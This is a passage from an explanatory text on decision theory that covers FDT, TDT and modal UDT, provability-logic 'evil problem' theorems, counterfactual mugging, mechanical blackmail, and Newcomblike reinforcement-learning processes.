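Abram Demski, who researches these theories, replied to MacAskill with a more exact standard. He suggested judging a plan by its expected utility, using the probabilities from before the agent learned which situation she was in. Anyone who poses a dilemma should also be able to say how people come to be in it, and those facts determine the probabilities.

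MacAskill objected that, under this standard, someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches should choose avocado even after finding that he prefers hummus. Demski answered that a plan can include different choices for different discoveries. The best plan by the original probabilities is to eat hummus if one turns out to prefer it, so the standard gives the right answer here. Its answers are more controversial when a predictor has responded to the plan itself, and a causal theorist can still ask why probabilities she has since revised should guide her.

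In the blog post *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn defends FDT and says that decision theories are about what kind of agent to be, which the critic omnizoid denies. The fact that FDT's followers earn more is close to decisive if Heighn is right, but irrelevant if omnizoid is.

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2026, when critics argued that FDT sometimes tells people to accept a loss they know will gain them nothing, because being disposed to accept it would have made such a situation less likely. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) reports that MacAskill and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog both consider this advice a decisive objection to FDT, while FDT's defenders insist that it makes sense. The post describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides have different aims. Followers of CDT want to know which act is best now,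 given everything that has already happened, while those of FDT want to know which commitments are best to have, and think a person should keep them even if she never had a chance to make them.

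## Can one algorithm do best on every decision-determined problem?

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to match Gloria's decisions even without the list of payoffs she relies on. The online post *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by drnickbone, describes two problems on which followers of TDT seem to do worse than other people.

### Omega simulates somebody else

In the first problem, Omega presents the usual two boxes and announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT on this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 either way, and Omega always tells the truth.

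A TDT agent knows that the simulated agent reasons exactly as it does and so made the same choice. The TDT agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000, because taking both would get it only $1,000.

A causal theorist can conclude from this reasoning that the opaque box is full. She isn't the simulated agent, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. An evidential theorist can do the same, because her own choice gives her no new evidence about what the simulated agent did.

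| | Chooser takes one box | Chooser takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| TDT recommends both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Most people can choose either column without affecting the row, but a TDT agent can't, because its choice always matches what TDT recommends. So it can get $1,000,000 or $1,000, but never $1,001,000.

The difference can be much larger than $1,000. As drnickbone points out, the transparent box could hold any amount up to $1,000,000. If it held $900,000, a TDT agent would still take only the opaque box and get $1,000,000, while everyone else would get $1,900,000.

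Omega never examines the chooser, so it isn't detecting followers of TDT and punishing them. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, and everyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. The problem therefore seems to be decision-determined. Gloria would take both boxes if she saw this list of payoffs, so TDT has failed to reproduce her decision.

Yet TDT's followers wouldn't do better if it recommended taking both boxes. The simulated agent would then take both, the opaque box would be empty, and nobody could get more than $1,000. The people who beat the TDT agent can collect a million dollars only because TDT recommends taking one box. If Omega simulated a follower of CDT instead, the opaque box would be empty for everyone.

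### The ten-box problem

In drnickbone's second problem, there are ten numbered boxes, and the chooser may take one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega used the one with the lowest number.

A TDT agent's chance of winning is the probability that it gives to its least likely box. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be greater than 0.1, so its chance is at most 10%, which it achieves by choosing every box with equal probability. All the boxes then tie, and the money goes into box 1. The agent wins $100,000 on average, while anyone else can work out where the money is and take the full $1 million. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent would average only $1,000, and everyone else could still get the million.

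In a simpler game, Omega simulates whoever is choosing and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated person doesn't take. A person who chooses predictably wins nothing. If she can toss a coin that Omega can't foresee, she wins half the time, and nobody can do better. In the ten-box problem, choosing at random also protects a TDT agent from complete failure, but others can still beat it because Omega simulates TDT no matter who is choosing and breaks ties by a known rule.

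The result depends on whether Omega can recognise an exact tie. If the TDT agent were very slightly less likely to take box 7, the money would be there, and other people would need equally precise knowledge of the agent to find it. If Omega only counted how often the simulated agent took each box and chose the lowest count, chance would usually decide where the money went, and nobody could expect to find it much more than 10% of the time. Omega must therefore either work out the exact probabilities from the agent's program or treat nearly equal counts as ties.

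### Is it fair to simulate a named theory?

Drnickbone considers both problems at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on what people choose, not how they choose it. The problems also meet the definition in Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class*, which excludes only payoffs that depend directly on an agent's algorithm.

One objection is that the choosers don't all have the same information. If Omega makes the same announcement to the simulated agent, it must be telling that agent about an even earlier simulation, and so on without end. Omega can avoid this by saying, "Either I have already simulated a TDT agent, or you are that simulated agent." A causal theorist then knows she is real, because she doesn't follow TDT, but a TDT agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. It lacks this useful information purely because of the theory it follows, even though Omega's announcement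 is the same for everyone.

Perhaps a TDT agent could look for a small difference between itself and the simulated agent. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, both run TDT and differ only in a comment that gives the program's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice must take one box, but Bob can see that it isn't the simulated program and take both.

This need not make Bob less willing to cooperate with Alice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where treating their decisions as linked would benefit both. Their positions in that game are symmetrical, since each faces a program identical to itself except for its name. In Omega's problem, Alice's choice determines what is in Bob's box, while Bob's choice has no effect on Alice. A well-designed program might therefore treat the decisions as linked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but separate in Omega's problem.

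That would help Bob, but it wouldn't make TDT unbeatable. Omega could simulate Bob instead, or reveal only that it had simulated some version of TDT. For any particular version, Omega can set a problem in which it simulates that version.

The problem remains even if Omega treats two theories alike. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The TDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both, so the opaque box is full half the time. The TDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent averages $501,000.

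The next table shows how an agent's average would depend on what its own theory and the other theory recommended.

| | Other theory recommends one box | Other theory recommends both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory recommends both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

An agent is $499,000 better off if its own theory recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. The CDT agent still finishes $1,000 ahead of the TDT agent because it benefits from TDT's recommendation without giving up the $1,000. So even when both groups face the same odds, the richer group may be following the theory whose recommendation benefits its members less.

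Yudkowsky and Soares met the same difficulty in the game that punishes anyone who acts as Fiona's copy does. They tentatively suggested comparing how followers of each theory do when the copy is of themselves, but they have no general method for doing this. In drnickbone's first problem, this kind of comparison strongly favours TDT. A TDT agent gets $1,000,000 when Omega simulates TDT, and a CDT agent gets $1,000 when Omega simulates CDT, the same amounts they win in Newcomb's Problem with a perfect predictor.

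The comparison removes TDT's disadvantage in the ten-box problem because any agent that Omega simulates has at most a 10% chance of finding the money, whichever theory it follows.

A rule that fair problems may not simulate a particular theory could be very hard to apply, because a problem might contain a calculation that always gives the same answers as TDT without naming it. Omega might also simulate an agent chosen at random from all those likely to exist, and most of them might happen to follow TDT. Omega would then have no special interest in TDT, but the effect on agents who follow it would be much the same.

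Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that a single theory might match or beat every rival on fair problems, if someone could define fairness satisfactorily. They had not found an intuitively fair dilemma in which functional decision theory loses. No theory can fulfill that hope if fairness requires only that the outcome depend on what the agent does.

Even Gloria runs into difficulty if someone gives a prize to anybody who acts differently from a copy of her facing the same problem. A correct list of payoffs would show that the copy's action wins nothing and that any other action wins the prize, so Gloria would choose one of the other actions. But the copy has the same list and chooses in the same way, so it would choose that action too, and the list would be wrong. Nobody can give Gloria a correct list for this problem. An agent that always picks the best decision can therefore exist for many decision-determined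 problems, but not for all.

### Provability logic

These arguments use phrases such as "reasons exactly as it does" without defining them. To turn the arguments into a theorem, we need an exact description of an agent that reasons about a problem containing a copy of the agent.

A short computer program can represent Newcomb's Problem with a perfect predictor. The program runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. The agent can't find its payoff by running this program, because the program would run the agent, which would run the program again, and so on forever. But the agent can look for proofs about what the program will do.

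The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a formal language for reasoning about such proofs. It adds one symbol, □, to ordinary logic. The formula □*A* means that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves *A*. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ means "not", so ¬□⊥ means that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction (it is consistent). The arrow → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if".

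A statement can be true without being provable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. So ¬□⊥ is true, but □¬□⊥ is false.

The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Martin Löb. Its most useful result for decision theory is the fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Suppose a formula *F*(*p*) mentions *p* only inside boxes, that is, in claims about what is provable. Then GL proves *B* ↔ *F*(*B*) for some sentence *B* that doesn't mention *p*, and any two such sentences are provably equivalent.

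For example, let *F*(*p*) be ¬□*p*, "*p* is not provable". A fixed point is a sentence that is true exactly if it isn't provable. One is ¬□⊥, "Peano arithmetic is consistent", because GL proves that this is true exactly if Peano arithmetic can't prove it. The theorem lets us replace the circular description with a sentence that doesn't refer to itself.

An agent, in this framework, is a list of sentences, one for each action it could take. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. A universe is a similar list of sentences about outcomes, arranged from best to worst. The other two definitions leave a gap to be filled:

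- A decision problem, *P*(*a*), is a universe with a slot for an agent.
- A decision theory, *T*(*u*), is an agent with a slot for a universe. It may mention the universe only inside boxes, because the agent can prove things about the universe but can't run it.

To find out what a theory *T* does on a problem *P*, we use the output of each as the input to the other. The resulting agent *A* satisfies *A* ↔ *T*(*P*(*A*)), which means that it does whatever *T* recommends in a universe containing *A*. The fixed point theorem guarantees that such an agent exists and that its action, and therefore its outcome, is determined.

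We can now define fairness. If *a* ↔ *b* means that two agents take the same action, a problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*)).

In words, it is provable that agents with the same actions get the same outcomes. This always holds if the problem mentions the agent only outside boxes (the provability operators). Such a problem can run the agent any number of times, but its outcomes don't depend on what anyone can prove about the agent. The program for Newcomb's Problem meets this condition.

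### Every theory has an evil problem

Drnickbone's argument can be stated as a theorem. As long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes, every decision theory in this framework has a provably extensional "evil" problem on which it gets only the second-best outcome, while a very simple alternative gets the best.

The idea is to reward anyone who acts differently from the theory. Let *a* be the agent that is actually choosing and *b* the agent whose action it should avoid. The outcomes are:

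- *F*₁(*a*, *b*), the best outcome, occurs if *a* and *b* act differently: ¬(*a* ↔ *b*).
- *F*₂(*a*, *b*), the second-best outcome, occurs if they act alike: *a* ↔ *b*.
- Any other outcome never occurs.

Exactly one of these must happen, because two agents either act alike or don't.

We would like *b* to be whatever the theory *T* does on this very problem. That sounds circular, but *T* mentions its universe only inside boxes, so we can use the fixed point theorem. It gives us an agent *B* such that

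*B* ↔ *T*(*F*(*B*, *B*)).

The evil problem is then *P*(*a*) = *F*(*a*, *B*), which compares the chooser's action with *B*'s action, now settled. Since *a* appears only outside boxes, the problem is provably extensional.

We still need to check that *T* acts as *B* does. The agent *A* that *T* produces on this problem must satisfy *A* ↔ *T*(*P*(*A*)). *B* also satisfies this condition, because *P*(*B*) is the same as *F*(*B*, *B*). Fixed points are unique up to provable equivalence, so *A* and *B* take the same action, and *T* gets the second-best outcome.

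To get the best outcome, an agent only has to act differently from *T*. If *T* takes action 1, the rule "always take action 2" succeeds without any reasoning about the problem. But it isn't a good rule in general, and it has its own evil problem, which rewards every agent that doesn't take action 2.

The theorem holds however much is at stake. For example, the best outcome might be a million dollars and the second-best nothing. A cleverer theory can't avoid the result, because the proof assumes only two things about how *T* chooses: it doesn't randomise, and it can't run its own universe. drnickbone's ten-box problem suggests that randomising wouldn't be enough to avoid the result.

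### How modal UDT can do best on any one problem

The evil problems show that no theory in this framework does best on every provably extensional problem. But for each such problem, modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory, does best if it starts with the right axioms. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) expresses such an agent in provability logic.

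Modal UDT considers the outcomes in order from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions and looks for a proof that "if I take this action, this outcome will occur". It takes the first action for which there is such a proof. If there is no such proof for any outcome and action, it takes action 1.

In general, an agent that needs to know whether a proof exists would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop. In this framework, an ordinary computer is enough, because a program can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Long formulas may take an impractical amount of time.

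Modal UDT provably gets the second-best outcome on its own evil problem when there are two actions and two outcomes. A proof that action 1 would bring it the best outcome would therefore also show that it doesn't take action 1. But modal UDT takes action 1 as soon as it finds such a proof, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof for action 1 or, for the same reason, for action 2.

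Modal UDT then moves on to the second-best outcome, proves that action 1 leads to it, and takes action 1, even though any agent that takes action 2 does better.

We worked out what modal UDT does by assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that about itself. Adding the axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove its own inconsistency, is enough here for a new version of modal UDT to carry out our reasoning. The new version can prove that the original takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

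This works for every provably extensional problem. Each action in such a problem leads to one outcome, whoever takes it, so there is a true table of the outcome of each action. The table may be hard to work out, but we can write it as a single sentence, φ, and give it to modal UDT as an extra axiom.

Let *j* be the best outcome in the table and *i* the first action that leads to it. The proof that modal UDT takes action *i* has two parts:

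1. Modal UDT can prove that action *i* leads to outcome *j*. The table says that an agent taking action *i* gets outcome *j*, and provable extensionality says that this applies to modal UDT too.
2. It won't stop at an earlier proof. Suppose it first found a proof that some other action leads to a better outcome than *j*. It would take that action, and since its axioms are true, it would get the better outcome. But the table contains no better outcome. If it first found a proof that an action before *i* leads to *j*, it would take that action and get *j*, although *i* is the first action that leads there.

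The second part deals with "if … then" statements in logic, which are automatically true when the first half is false. For example, "if I take action 1, I will get a million dollars" is true of any agent that doesn't take action 1. Relying on such a statement could mislead an agent. But modal UDT takes the action named in the first proof it finds, which makes the first half of the statement true, so the agent must get the stated outcome.

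This result is compatible with the evil problems. For each problem there is an axiom that lets modal UDT do best, but no one axiom works for all of them. Modal UDT with any particular axiom is a decision theory, so it has its own evil problem. A version with a stronger axiom can solve that problem, but it has an evil problem too. The stronger version does better because it isn't the agent in the simulation, just as Bob can take both boxes when Omega has simulated Alice.

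*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem that compares modal UDT directly with other decision theories. For any decision theory *T* and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as *T* if it has true axioms that prove what *T* does on the problem and what outcome *T* gets.

Suppose *T* takes action 2 and gets the third-best outcome. Because the problem is provably extensional, modal UDT can prove that taking action 2 would get it the third-best outcome. It checks better outcomes first, so it either finds a proof that some action leads to one of them or gets an outcome as good as *T*'s.

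Modal UDT doesn't need to be given the payoff table in advance. Every sentence of GL without variables becomes provable or refutable once we add an axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough *n*, where □ⁿ stands for *n* boxes in a row. Larger values of *n* give stronger assumptions about the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and ¬□□⊥ is the case where *n* is 2. With a large enough *n*, modal UDT can work out the table and find the best action, but no single value of *n* is large enough for every problem.

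One defense of modal UDT is that its rivals beat it on evil problems because they have more information, not because they choose better. To beat it deliberately, a rival has to work out what modal UDT will do. That takes further reasoning, so an agent with more time to reason, or stronger axioms, can be expected to do better sometimes. A rule such as "always take action 2" uses no information about the problem and wins by luck. In either case, modal UDT would do as well if it could prove which action the rival takes and what payoff it gets.

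This is a reasonable defence of how modal UDT uses what it can prove, but it means giving up the original hope of finding one algorithm that does best on every decision-determined problem. An agent has to start with some set of axioms. If Omega knows which ones, it can choose a problem that those axioms are too weak to solve.

### Running an agent and proving what it will do

The favourable results also require the universe to run the agent. They fail, even in very simple problems, if outcomes depend on what someone can prove about the agent's action.

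Suppose an agent can go left or right, and there are only two outcomes, good and bad. Consider two universes:

- In the Left universe, the outcome is good exactly if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent goes left.
- In the Right universe, the outcome is good exactly if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent goes right.

An agent can get the good outcome in the Left universe by always going left, or in the Right universe by always going right, but no decision theory in this framework gets it in both. An ideal decision theory would presumably recognise which universe it was in and go in the correct direction.

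If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so every claim of the form □*A* would be true. A decision theory in this framework refers to its universe only through such claims. They would no longer distinguish the two universes, so the theory would make the same decision in both. Peano arithmetic can itself prove that if it is inconsistent, the theory makes the same decision in both universes.

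Suppose some theory did get the good outcome in both universes. Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the theory goes left in the Left universe and right in the Right universe, and therefore that the theory acts differently in the two. But Peano arithmetic also proves that the theory would act the same way in both if arithmetic were inconsistent. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can't do unless it is inconsistent. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such theory.

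Adding a true axiom to the agent doesn't help, because the universes still use proofs in ordinary Peano arithmetic. Modal UDT's extra axioms let it prove more about its surroundings, but they don't make its action easier for a predictor to prove.

The two universes aren't provably extensional. For example, suppose an agent goes left if Peano arithmetic is consistent and right otherwise. It does go left, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this, so the agent gets the bad outcome in the Left universe. An agent that always goes left gets the good outcome. The two agents take the same action but get different outcomes because one agent's action is easier to prove.

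Strictly speaking, the Left universe also fails Yudkowsky's test for a decision-determined problem, since its outcome depends on whether Peano arithmetic can prove which action the agent's algorithm takes, as well as on the decision itself. The predictor that was always wrong about left-handed people similarly made the outcome depend on handedness.

But Yudkowsky meant his class to include problems with predictors, and his definition doesn't restrict how a predictor makes its forecasts. In provability logic, a universe can make the forecast by running the agent, and the problem can still be provably extensional. A predictor that has to prove what the agent will do may fail to foresee a choice that the agent will make.

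The optimality results therefore cover Newcomb's Problem when the predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent, but not when the predictor relies on proofs. They also don't cover games in which two programs read each other's code and each tries to prove what the other will do. An agent can be good at proving things about its surroundings and still do badly in such a game, because its opponent may be unable to prove that the agent will cooperate.

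## What if the payoff depends on choices never faced, or on how the agent thinks?

In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor responds to a choice that every player eventually faces. Gibbard and Harper also imagined a version in which most people never face the choice that matters. The player opens the opaque box first, sees what is in it, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. In their story, 10,000 of a million players (1%) found $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000.

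If the chooser has already looked inside the opaque box and found the million, causal and evidential theorists agree that she should take the thousand too. Doing so brings her total to $1,001,000, and it can't be bad news about the box because she already knows what it contains. A good predictor foresees this choice, so followers of both theories usually find the box empty. Greene therefore denies that the evidential theorist's riches in the ordinary puzzle vindicate her theory, since someone who would leave the thousand could ask her why she isn't rich in this version. He also notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who would leave it "insane".

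An evidential theorist should even pay a large sum not to look in the box before choosing, although looking can't change what is in it. If she chooses without looking, she takes one box and expects $990,000 from a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If she looks, she will also take the $1,000 whatever she sees, so she expects only $11,000, provided the predictor foresees that she will look.

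Suppose that everyone in Gibbard and Harper's story who found an empty box took the thousand. Then the people who took the thousand averaged about $1,101, while those who left it got $1,000,000. But among the people who saw the million, those who took the thousand got $1,000 more than those who left it. The predictor left the other 990,000 people's boxes empty because of what it expected them to do with a full box. They never saw a full box, so the record doesn't include what they would have done with one.

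### Two ways to forecast the choice

The predictor has one choice to forecast when the boxes are closed. But if the chooser looks inside them first, her choice may depend on what she sees, so the predictor could forecast either what she will actually do or what she would do if she saw the million. The table shows what each of four plans earns if the predictor is never wrong.

| Plan | Predictor forecasts what she will do | Predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the million |
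|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | No forecast comes true | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the first kind of predictor, the second plan would make either forecast true, so the rule doesn't determine what the predictor puts in the box. The third plan would make either forecast false. The second kind of predictor avoids both problems, so each plan has a definite payoff.

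Even so, the problem isn't decision-determined. Someone with the third plan takes one box and gets nothing, while someone who always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Their payoffs differ because of what the first person would have done with a full box, which she never saw. Yudkowsky lets a mechanism use only decisions that the agent definitely faces in the dilemma. A predictor that makes mistakes would sometimes show her a full box, but she still wouldn't be certain to face that decision.

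Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what Fiona, their functional decision theorist, does when she sees the million. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do, and *q* is the probability that she would take both boxes if the opaque one were empty.

- Take one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10
- Take both on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

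If *q* is 1, the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, so she leaves the thousand behind. She can see that the box is full, but when she imagines taking both, she imagines her procedure giving a different output, in which case she would probably have found the box empty.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) goes further by asking the chooser to hand over money with no prospect of getting anything back. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts she would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money after explaining all this.

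| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, almost anyone would want to be a person who pays. After tails, the agent should refuse under both CDT and EDT, since she knows she can't get the $10,000. The problem falls outside Yudkowsky's class because after heads, the prize depends on how she would have answered a request that Omega never makes.

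### Mechanical blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

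A victim who has received the letter can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000, and under CDT and EDT he should pay. The blackmailer can work this out, so she sends him the letter. She doesn't send it to people who would refuse. They keep their money because of how they would decide if they received the letter, even though they make no decisions in this dilemma.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar, earlier case with higher stakes. An AI system trades on the stock market, and a researcher can predict its behavior from its source code. The researcher threatens to crash the market with a virus, which would cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and releases the virus only if sure of being paid, so a system that would refuse is safe.

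If the blackmailer is never wrong, nobody who would refuse ever has to. But suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Of 10,000 such people, nine receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. If all 10,000 would pay instead, they would lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusing is therefore the better plan on average, and Fiona refuses even after she receives the letter, knowing that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

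The two plans cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that Fiona pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%.)

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that these conclusions are odd, and that enough oddness might be a reason to expect FDT to fail on some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. They reply that causal theorists also have to imagine something impossible. A causal theorist who faces a perfect predictor imagines proving it wrong, while Fiona imagines never having received the letter she is holding. This answers the charge that only FDT relies on strange suppositions, but it does little for the nine people who each lose a million dollars. Critics of FDT had positions like theirs in mind in the dispute of 2026.

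### Policy-determined problems

All three dilemmas treat people alike if they have the same policy, including for situations they never meet. We can call such problems policy-determined:

outcome = *M*(policy, chance).

Every decision-determined problem is also policy-determined, because a policy settles each decision the agent faces. The reverse is false, as the blackmail case shows.

Yudkowsky defends the narrower limit by arguing that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one. In both, the agent makes the same number of choices, and those choices settle the outcome. It seems fair to hold people responsible for choices they make, even if someone foresaw them, but it is less obvious that a person is responsible for what she would have done with a letter that never came.

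Imitating the winners still works in the wider class, which is what made decision-determined problems interesting. Anyone who adopts a policy of refusing blackmail does as well as everyone else with that policy, whatever her genes or reasons. An agent like Gloria who had a correct list of policies and their average payoffs could pick the best one, and nobody could expect to beat her. But she would have to keep using the probabilities she had at the start. In counterfactual mugging, she would pay because heads and tails were equally likely at the start, even though she can see that the coin landed tails.

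The wider class also needs a limit. If a policy covered every situation a person could meet, the class would include the mind reader who pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness excludes the mind reader, but they evidently count the blackmail as fair, since they use it to show that FDT does better than its rivals. It therefore seems reasonable to limit the policy to situations that the dilemma itself could produce, whether or not the agent ends up in them.

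### A formal model

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a mathematical model of problems that respond to policies. They call it a Newcomblike decision process, and it has five parts:

- a finite set of states, *S*
- a finite set of actions, *A*
- a transition rule, *T*(*s*, *a*, π), which gives the odds of each next state
- a reward rule, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π), which gives the reward, possibly at random, for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′
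- a discount factor, γ, which gives later rewards less weight

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, is the same except that *T* and *R* don't depend on π.

The motivating example is an experiment in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The experiment may show that careful driving is better, because it prevents accidents at the cost of slightly longer journeys. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut them off. The experiment missed this effect because it measured individual careful acts, and the effect arises only when other drivers know the car's policy.

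Their version of Newcomb's Problem has one state and small prizes. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 10*p* + 5, so taking both is better by 5 under any fixed policy. But the average for the whole policy is

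*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues don't discuss Yudkowsky's classes, but the classes fit into the model if the states describe the agent's surroundings and not the agent herself. (If "has the gene" could be a state, the gum problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.)

| Class | How *T* and *R* may use the policy | Example |
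|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Not at all | Vending machine |
| Decision-determined | Only for states the agent is certain to reach | Newcomb's Problem |
| Policy-determined | For any state | Mechanical blackmail |

The first two classes are harder to separate than they look in the table. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the more familiar Newcomb's Problem, in which the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and nobody can randomise unpredictably. In that model, taking one box gives a 99% chance of the million. The model includes the odds that go with each action but not whether the money went into the box before or after it, and Yudkowsky's classes depend on that timing.

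### Which learners find the best policy?

Bell and colleagues study programs that estimate the reward for each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that these programs can settle only on ratifiable policies, such as taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

The proof assumes that the program keeps trying every action. If it stops experimenting, the actions it still uses must have equal payoffs, but an action it has abandoned might have a higher one. A program that always takes one box meets this weaker condition because it uses only one action. It could therefore keep winning the larger prize forever, but only because it had stopped checking whether taking both boxes would have a higher payoff.

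Another of their examples shows how much a program can lose. The program chooses between two actions, and *x* is the probability that it takes the first. The first action pays −100(*x* − ½)² + 1, and the second pays 1 less. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. But the first action always pays more than the second, so a program that keeps experimenting can settle only on taking it every time, which pays −24. A program that stopped experimenting couldn't settle on the best policy either, because that policy mixes two actions with unequal payoffs.

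These programs do find the best policy in some problems. In one, based on an old story, Death predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. Bell and colleagues use a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad than meeting him in Damascus, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. A program reliably learned this mixture if it became more decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a program of this kind almost certainly never settles on any policy.

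Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on programs that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Such a program ends up with the best of the policies it considers, but there may be too many to try. Two actions in each of 20 states give more than a million policies, even without randomising.

The same contrast appears when the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing. A program that judges each action separately would learn to take the thousand as well whenever it found the million, and would then stop finding the million. A program that compares whole policies would learn to leave the thousand.

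### Agent Simulates Predictor

So far, the payoffs have depended on what agents do or would do, regardless of how they think. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle by Gary Drescher, the agent's way of thinking matters more directly. The agent faces Newcomb's Problem with enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor has far less computing power and can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons.

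The agent therefore works out what the predictor has forecast, treats the forecast as a fact that doesn't depend on its choice, and takes both boxes. The predictor knows that an agent this powerful will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent with less computing power couldn't calculate the forecast, so it would have to reason that the predictor is probably right about it. It would then take one box and get the million.

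Whether this problem is decision-determined depends on how the predictor treats other agents. If it correctly forecasts every agent's choice, then everyone who takes one box gets the million, and the powerful agent misses out only because its own reasoning leads it to take both. But a predictor with little computing power may understand only simple agents. If it leaves the box empty whenever it can't follow an agent's reasoning, then a complicated agent that takes one box gets nothing, while a simple agent that does the same gets the million. The payoff then depends on how the agent thinks, as it did with predictors that had to prove what an agent would do.

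Wei Dai thinks the puzzle captures something about real bargaining. In a game he describes, a person and a powerful agent that follows his updateless decision theory (UDT) each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person doesn't understand UDT but has heard that the agent predicts people well, so she writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. It does, and writes 1 because any larger number would get it nothing. The agent therefore gets $8 less than the person, even though it is the better predictor.

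### Bargaining with a rock

A similar objection uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing if she refuses. Suppose the second player follows a theory in the same family as FDT. She won't reliably accept $1 from someone who reasons about her, because people would then always offer her $1. She might accept it 55% of the time, so that anyone who demands $9 averages $4.95 and would do slightly better by proposing an even split.

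But suppose the demand for $9 comes from a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock doesn't respond to her policy, so refusing would gain her nothing, and she takes the $1. The rock gets $9, while a reasoner who makes the same demand averages less than $5.

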